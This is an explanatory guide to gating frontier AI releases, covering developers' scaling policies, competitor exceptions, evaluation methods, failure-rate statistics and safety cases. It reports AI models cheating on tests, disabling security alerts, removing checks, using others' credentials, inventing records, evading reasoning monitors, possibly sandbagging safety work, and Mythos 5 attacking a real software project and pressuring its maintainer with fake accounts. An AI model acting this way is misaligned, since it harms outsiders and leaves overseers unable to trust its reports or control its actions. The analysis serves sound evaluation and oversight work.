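Criteria written in advance can be exact, such as a pass mark, or general, such as a requirement to make a convincing argument. An exact threshold is easy to check and hard to argue away when a launch is near, but it can also turn out to be wrong, perhaps when a model is already waiting for release.

Anthropic has gradually moved towards relying on judgement. Its first policy, in 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance, including details such as how much computing power to use in drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024 it instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the capability thresholds. It said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

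Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models, so version 3, released in February 2026, instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

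The new version also removed language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe two reasons for the rewrite, competition and a bad incentive in the old policy. The incentive shows how a strict rule can bias the measurement it depends on. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

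Version 3 still contains thresholds, and the one for automated research shows how difficult they are to write. One way to cross it is for AI to progress twice as fast as expected, plausibly in part because of automated research. Anthropic explains that if capabilities would normally grow ninefold in a year by its measure, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. The company revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits it has been hard to put into practice.

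These are good reasons not to let a single score decide a release, but much weaker reasons to choose the standard after seeing the score. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, which makes an argument harder to check than a number.

One workable compromise is to let reviewers use their judgement mainly to add caution. They may refuse a candidate that passed every test, for instance because they suspect it could distinguish the tests from real use, but they may approve one that failed only through an existing exceptions procedure. If a test proves flawed, the developer can replace it in writing and run the new version as a fresh round. This will sometimes hold back a safe model, but it is easier to decide honestly whether to accept that drawback before anyone knows which model will be affected.

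### Exceptions for competitors

Developers are most tempted to make an exception when a rival has already released a similar system. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

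Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already done so, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause is somewhat narrower, since it concerns the level of safeguards and comes with conditions. But competitors can influence a decision even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, because the advisory group that reviews safeguards routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The wording may change, since OpenAI has said that it is rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

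The case for the clause is that withholding a better protected model prevents little harm if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a poorly protected one. Withholding it also drives customers towards the careless developer. And a public rule with conditions is better than a quiet decision to do the same thing.

One objection to such a clause is that outsiders can rarely inspect a rival's safeguards well enough to verify them rigorously. Being "more protective" also requires little if the rival has almost no protection. If every developer had such a clause, all of them could end up only slightly more protective than the most careless one. The argument also applies only to harms where the attacker can switch models. A rival's release does not reduce the risk that a model breaks out of its developer's own systems.

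Most of Anthropic's commitments, by contrast, make its own requirements stricter in response to competitors' behaviour. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This holds only while it believes it has a significant lead.
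- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments are attractive because they call for restraint when it is most likely to help, and they reward other developers for being careful. Their weakness is that the triggers may seldom apply, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether they do. In a close race with one careless competitor, perhaps the most likely situation, neither of the first two commitments requires a delay, although the company says it would strongly consider one anyway.

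In that situation, Anthropic relies on marginal-risk reasoning, the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. If it proceeds partly on this basis while the industry's overall risk is high, Anthropic must compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors' in its risk report, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Ordinarily, only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need to approve it.

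Williams and Freund were negative at first but now think this is better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have honoured its implied promise to pause, which the company believes would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. Or it could have left the promise in place and used an escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that the added risk was small even when it was not. They prefer that the company openly state what it will actually do. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the extra transparency.

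Exceptions can widen when they are revised, as that escape clause did. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version covered any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Marginal-risk arguments also don't account well for cumulative risk. Five developers may each be right that their own model adds little risk, even though the five models together add a lot.

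A developer that wants a competitor exception should therefore keep it narrow. The trigger should be something an outsider can check, such as a rival's public release, rather than a forecast of what the rival might do. The exception should name the safeguards it relaxes and the kinds of misuse they guard against, and it should require approval from someone more senior than the usual decision owner. The developer should disclose the exception before the launch and end it if the rival improves its protection.

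### Shared limits

Developers would need these exceptions less if they all stopped at the same point. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone (quoted in International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026).

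Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, developed the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September did real harm to its competitive position.

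Alongside other evaluations, they prefer to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token. Raising the base of the logarithm to that power gives the perplexity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. He argues that the measure stays informative as ordinary benchmarks become too easy.

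Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, says that Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that loss alone cannot contain the risk, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. He compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

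| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He prefers combining several checks, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the developer, and a delay before a developer uses a new model internally to build its successor.

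The table is strong evidence against using loss alone, but weaker evidence against Altman and Brockman's proposal to use it with other evaluations. Loss is also hard to compare across companies because different datasets and ways of dividing text into tokens give different scores, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Computing power, the obvious alternative, has problems too. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is fewer than people tend to assume.

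Verification looks like a bigger obstacle than the choice of metric. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's essay leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke it. OpenAI calculates its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants compliance enforced by law, with public agencies or licensed testers able to block a model. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called his own proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Until developers or governments settle those details, a reviewer cannot assume that competitors will stop at the same limit as the reviewer's own company.

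## What the evaluations must show

Once a developer has written its pass criteria, it needs evidence of whether the model meets them. A gate should require five kinds: dangerous-capability tests, alignment tests (which check whether the model behaves as its developer intends), attacks on the safeguards, a comparison with the previous model, and observation of the model in real use. No standard list exists, and Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. These five are a reasonable minimum because each can catch failures that the others miss.

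### Dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability test measures how much harm a model could do, or help someone do, without restrictions. Testers switch off the safeguards, give the model suitable tools and try to get its best performance, a process called elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, caps the computing power a model may use in a test, and reports that raising those caps changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve.

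AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. This result implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% in that set-up. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI disclosed that the network had no human defenders, that one of the Windows protections had been turned off, and that a router error gave the models a better starting position than intended. But a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the results, so AISI treats them as the models' minimum ability.

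A failed attempt is harder to interpret. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the successes it observed with this earlier OpenAI model did not extend to fully hardened targets. Yet in AISI's test the same model broke into a hardened network in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours. The targets differed, and the router error may have helped the model. Still, a reviewer who had taken Irregular's finding as the limit of the model's ability would have been too confident.

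Scores can also be too high, because a model that cheats can pass without having the skill. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. CyberScoop reports that AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. Testers therefore need to check that each task is solvable and examine how the model solved it, as well as record the score.

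### Alignment tests

Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it respects a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes three approaches: fixed tests, observation in training and deployment, and adversarial auditing.

The fixed tests, which OpenAI calls static evals, are sets of tasks with defined grading criteria. When staff identify a failure, they often write tasks that would reveal it and run them on later models. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 check whether agents bypass explicit refusals, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

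Fixed tests are good for tracking known problems, but they can miss new ones. They are also less informative if the developer trained the model on similar tasks, since a good score may then reflect practice. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A reviewer should want a system card to include both statements when it is first published.

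In adversarial auditing, OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave. The auditing agents change the task or environment, see how the model responds and adjust their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Anthropic ran a similar search in summer 2026 on models from six developers, including its own.

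An audit can establish that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, because the auditor deliberately looks for the worst cases. An audit that finds no failures may only mean that the auditor was not skilled enough to find them. OpenAI turns validated audit findings into fixed tests, which it can use to compare models. Audits and fixed tests will not necessarily catch a model that sabotages work only when it is confident of success, a limitation that UK AISI acknowledges in its own methods.

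### Attacks on safeguards

Safeguard tests measure whether protections hold against someone trying to defeat them. Testers switch on the safeguards in the configuration proposed for release, then attack them by hand or with automated tools. They should test each layer separately as well as the whole system, since a strong filter can hide that the model itself no longer refuses anything.

The usual weakness of evaluations is that testers put in less effort than a determined attacker would. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from CAISI, a US government centre, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, and if they had stopped there, their report would have been wrongly reassuring. After more work, they combined the flaws with another technique and got past the product's protections about half the time.

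Safeguard results also go out of date as attacks improve, so a model that resists every older jailbreak may not resist a new one. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks that work even against the best defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets around a model's safeguards on many different requests. Models whose weights anyone can download need further tests, because users can retrain them. AISI found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open biological models was effective, but that the effect might not survive retraining.

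Testers should also attack monitors, since they are safeguards too. OpenAI found that its Astra-class models, when instructed to, could evade the monitors that read their reasoning under adversarial conditions. This finding concerns what the models can do when told to, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. Even so, a monitor that flags nothing is now weaker evidence that a model is safe to release.

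### Comparison with the previous model

Comparing a candidate with its predecessor shows whether a known risk has grown. Testers run both models on the same tasks with the same settings and budget. OpenAI also has different models continue de-identified real conversations from the same point, while another model simulates any tool responses.

Some tests become too easy to measure further gains in ability. On Irregular's individual tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for Sol. The next comparison will therefore need harder tasks.

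Rare failures need far more runs than people expect. The number of independent runs per model needed to detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change that is really there. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs per model, while a rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200. With 300 runs per model, testers would notice the rise from 1% to 2% less than one time in five.

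A finding of "no significant difference" between the candidate and the old model may mean only that the test was too small. The developer would do better to decide in advance how large an increase it could accept, then require enough runs to rule out anything larger. Even ruling that out does not show that the candidate is safe, since the old model may have been a poor standard.

### Observation in real use

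Real tasks are longer and messier than tests, and they produce situations that nobody thought to test. Before external release, most evidence of how a model handles them has to come from internal deployment. OpenAI monitors the work its models do for staff and tracks warning signs during reinforcement learning. It disclosed one case that a test author might never have imagined, in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

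Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that this evidence is essential. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before broad internal use of the model as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, during monitored internal use. Anthropic was worried about long tasks on networked systems, which are hard to test thoroughly in a short time.

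Observation also has gaps. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and when a safeguard blocks an action, no one sees what the model would have done next. Rare failures may take months to appear. An AI company's staff use models differently from the public, and models are difficult to compare when users and tasks change. Some failures are too serious to wait for, which is one reason to look for them in simulations first.

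### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of tasks. The chance that it gets through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, called the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a million tasks at that rate |
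|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test has not shown that. Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the failure. A developer might tolerate 3,000 badly formatted spreadsheets in a million tasks, but not 3,000 deleted databases. The developer would need 300,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to ten failures in a million. For severe harms, a developer will usually have to rely on safeguards and limits on access as well as test results.

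The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that the grader catches every failure, that the test tasks resemble real ones and that nobody reran the test until it showed no failures. The runs are often not independent because testers repeat the same scenarios. If each scenario is run m times and the results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of runs is roughly n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. For example, with 100 scenarios run three times each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 150 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2%.

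Harder scenarios can partly compensate for a small number of tests. If the model fails ten times as often in the test scenarios as in ordinary use, then a test with no failures implies an upper bound on the failure rate that is ten times lower for ordinary use than for the test scenarios. But the factor of ten is an assumption, and testers can only check it by observing real use.

### Evaluation awareness

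Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes even a very large test less informative about real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 800 of 1,000 clean runs. Only the other 200 are good evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that condition rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. The bound could be higher still, because the model may have suspected a test in some of those 200 runs without writing it down.

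The problem has grown as models have improved. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 2.3% of runs. After training intended to reduce covert misbehaviour, the share rose to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Some of the training's apparent benefit could therefore have come from the models noticing the test. OpenAI says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

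Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them more freely, which would make the test result too pessimistic. OpenAI recently studied models that often reason about how they will be graded, a behavior it calls metagaming. To its surprise, these models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in production, which suggests that test scores can help rank models even when the measured failure rates are wrong.

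Testers can make their simulations more realistic and compare test results with later behaviour in use. They should also report how often the model suspected a test, whether this seemed to make its behaviour better or worse, and the failure rate in the remaining runs. None of these measures fully solves the problem, particularly since each new generation of models may notice flaws that the last one missed.

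### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

An AISI test published in September 2026 illustrates most of these difficulties. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) studied whether models would attack outsiders to finish a cybersecurity exercise. In a supply-chain attack, someone slips malicious code into software that the real target uses.

The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts at the exercise had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. They ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Another model simulated the environment, so no real system was at risk. The tests ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

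GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. The gap between Astra and Sol is too large to be chance, even if each scenario counts only once. Some runs ended before the model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. But the scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so 29% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary work.

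Further experiments used the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks by Astra in early testing. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal but don't solve the problem. Astra sent at least one request for permission in 82% of runs on these scenarios. It always received the same automated reply, telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as approval.

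Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, which may explain some of the attacks. Souly and colleagues still found its behaviour concerning, because it also attacked targets that it had described as probably real. Some of its reasons for suspicion were wrong. For example, it called one string fake for being 63 characters long, when the string had the correct 64. Attacking outsiders also broke the instructions, whether or not the outsiders were real.

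OpenAI got the opposite ranking from its own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Both results may be accurate, since the tests used different situations. A reviewer would have concluded that the problem was fixed from OpenAI's figures alone, or that it was getting worse from AISI's alone. Whether a model stays in scope apparently depends so much on the situation that no single test can establish it.

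### What replaying the July incident showed

An incident during one of its tests gave AISI a practical reason to study this behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI later replayed the incident in simulation.

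The replays started from the summary of earlier work that the model had received partway through its task. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to this summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification. In some, they let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

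With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate with that section could be from about 3% to 31%. Developers usually put such instructions in the system or user prompt, where they might work better.

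In a separate replay by Anthropic from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

What Mythos 5 said differed from what it did, and most of the other models AISI examined showed a similar gap, although its size depended on the exact question. A developer therefore cannot rely on a questionnaire about right and wrong to predict how a model will act after hours of failed attempts at a task. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file written for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. It could also mislead monitors if they accept the model's explanation of what it is doing.

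They then ran the broader supply-chain test on eight models.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models look far better than Mythos 5, but they also flagged a possible alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Mythos 5 flagged a possible test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards.

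The two zeros also have different explanations. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's zero may therefore reflect limited ability more than restraint, and a more capable successor could attack.

### Models that do evaluation work

Developers and testers increasingly use models to write test scenarios, simulate the environment, audit other models and grade results. AISI used Claude Opus 5 as the auditor and grader in the eight-model test, which also tested Opus 5 itself. Tests of this size would be very slow without this help. But if a model does the work badly and its output doesn't show it, the resulting report can show no problems because the testing was poor.

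OpenAI conceded in its September system card that it would probably not catch Astra covertly underperforming, according to the AI publication Transformer. Researchers warned that misaligned models could therefore cause tests of how well people can monitor them to reach false conclusions. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that Astra was already underperforming on safety-related tasks it didn't like.

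One employee's worry does not show that the problem exists, but designing and running safety tests is itself safety work, so a developer should check for the problem before trusting a model with that work. The developer could, for example, give the model matched tasks, some presented as safety work and others as ordinary engineering, and compare the results.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four earlier frontier models directly for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed cases, although two Claude models often refused to help. An open refusal is inconvenient but much less dangerous than sabotage, because the researchers know they have to get the work done some other way.

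If the model grading the transcripts catches only a share s of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is about 3/(s × n). A grader that catches 60% raises the bound for 1,000 clean runs from 0.3% to 0.5%. To estimate s, testers can plant known failures among the transcripts and count how many the grader finds. The planted cases should look like the others, and people should read a random sample of the transcripts the grader passed. Giving some of the grading to another developer's model would also help, unless both models miss the same failures.

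### The evidence list

Before a release decision, the reviewers should have a short document that lists the following for every test.

- **Exact version tested.** The list should identify the frozen release candidate, or explain how the tested version differed from it.
- **Settings.** Testers should record the reasoning effort, time and computing budget, which safeguards were on, and any faults in the set-up. AISI's disclosure of its router error is a good example.
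- **Sample sizes.** The number of scenarios and the number of runs per scenario should appear separately, with the failures and an upper bound or range. A percentage alone is not enough.
- **Elicitation effort.** Reviewers need to know who tried to draw out the dangerous ability or defeat the safeguard, how long they spent and what they would have tried with more time.
- **Grading and awareness.** The list should name the people or models that graded the results, give the share of planted failures they caught, and state how often the model suspected a test.
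- **Known gaps.** These include risks that nobody tested and tests that ended early. In AISI's eight-model test, for instance, Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low.
- **Results that went the wrong way.** Every test on which the candidate did worse than its predecessor, or worse than the testers expected, belongs here, even if it still passed. If there are none, the testers should say how hard they looked.

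## Writing the safety case or risk report

Somebody has to argue from the test results to a conclusion about whether to release the model, and write the argument down so that other people can challenge it. A list of results isn't enough, because it might contain 40 results, some reassuring and some not, without explaining how each bears on the harms the developer is worried about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that a model's risk is low. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

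### What a safety case contains

A safety case applies only to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), so a case for letting 50 engineers use an agent doesn't cover selling it to the public. A usable case has six parts:

- The **top claim** is the conclusion the developer wants reviewers to accept, about one release candidate, one group of users and a stated harm.
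- **Sub-claims** are smaller claims that would together make the top claim true.
- The **argument** explains why the sub-claims are enough.
- **Evidence**, such as a test result or an access log, supports each sub-claim.
- **Assumptions** are whatever the argument takes for granted.
- **Defeaters** are conditions that would defeat a claim if they turned out to hold.

Test results alone provide evidence but no argument that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, asks developers to be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, so the requirement also applies before release.

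### Four types of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual classification, which has four types of argument. A developer can argue that the model could not cause the harm even without restraints (inability), that restraints on the model would prevent the harm (control), or that the model could cause the harm but would not, because it behaves as intended (trustworthiness). The fourth type, deference, is meant for much more powerful systems, and the developer relies on a credible AI adviser's judgement that the system is safe. Deference mostly shifts the problem to the adviser, which then needs a safety case of its own.

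A later paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), sets out an inability argument in detail. It identifies ways a model could help a cyberattacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and argues that a model that fails the tasks would also be unable to help in a real attack. That argument is hard to make for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a hardened test network on every attempt. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that might leak its developer's data. Its argument holds only if the testers have drawn out the agent's full ability, the restraints work as well in use as in testing, and the developer is cautious in predicting risk in use from the test results.

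Real cases usually mix the types. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Anthropic did not consider these points sufficient on their own, so it also analysed the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 added a claim that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment. The addition makes sense because an assessment that the model can manipulate is weak evidence.

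### A small case for a coding agent

Suppose a developer wants to give a coding agent to a few business customers for a trial of 100,000 tasks. The agent might permanently destroy customer data, and the decision owner has decided in advance to accept at most a 5% chance of this happening during the trial. Any competent coding agent can delete a database, so the developer can't use an inability argument and instead combines trustworthiness and control arguments. All the figures are invented.

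| Sub-claim | Evidence | Figure used | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely attempts a destructive action | No attempts in 3,000 realistic test runs | 0.1% of tasks | The agent behaved well because it recognised the tests |
| The sandbox, which separates the agent from live systems, stops nearly all attempts | None of the testers' 600 attacks got through | 0.5% of attempts | Customers connect tools that the testers never tried |
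| The monitor stops nearly everything that gets past the sandbox | It missed 20 of 400 planted attacks | 10% of escapes | Some tasks bypass the monitor, or real attacks are better hidden than the planted ones |

The first two figures are 95% upper bounds, calculated with the 3/n rule for tests with no observed failures. The third is an observed 5%, raised to 10% to be cautious.

The argument is that data is lost only if the candidate makes an attempt, escapes the sandbox and goes undetected by the monitor. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.001 × 0.005 × 0.1, or 5 losses per 10 million tasks. Over 100,000 tasks the expected number of losses is 0.05, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%, which is just low enough for the candidate to pass.

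The calculation assumes that the monitor reads every task. Suppose that a fifth of the tasks are scheduled overnight and run on a different server, where nobody switched the monitor on. Those 20,000 tasks add 0.1 expected losses and the other 80,000 add 0.04. The chance of at least one loss rises to 13%, well over the limit, although every test result in the table is still correct. The test results alone would give a reviewer no reason to ask about overnight tasks, but a reviewer who sees the assumption written down can ask for the server logs.

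Something very similar happened at Anthropic. Its safeguards against biological weapons include classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, some traffic from outside contractors who rated its models' answers did not pass through these classifiers. The gap involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later rescanned the exchanges and found 1,197 potentially worrying conversations. It manually reviewed the external ones that were not tests of its defences, and found no clearly concerning use that had given anyone significant help towards a weapon.

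According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk, revising the verdict in its February 2026 report. This was the right response, because the lack of apparent harm was partly luck and the February argument had relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off.

The coding case also assumes that the monitor catches the agent's real escapes as reliably as it caught planted attacks. An agent skilled enough to escape may also be better at hiding its actions. If the monitor misses half of the real escapes, the chance of a loss is 22%, even with the monitor running on every task. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models that depend on each other in a similar way. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions,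 strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the last claim is false, a record of no observed attempts is much weaker evidence.

Finally, the case may omit a route to the harm. The agent could write a faulty script that a customer approves and runs, which would destroy data without the agent escaping the sandbox. No figure in the table covers this. The developer would have to add a sub-claim about it or narrow the top claim.

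### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, 2026. The guidelines have three parts and cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The first part, on technical safeguards, covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. They should use versions of the model saved during training to attack their own sandboxes, and store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

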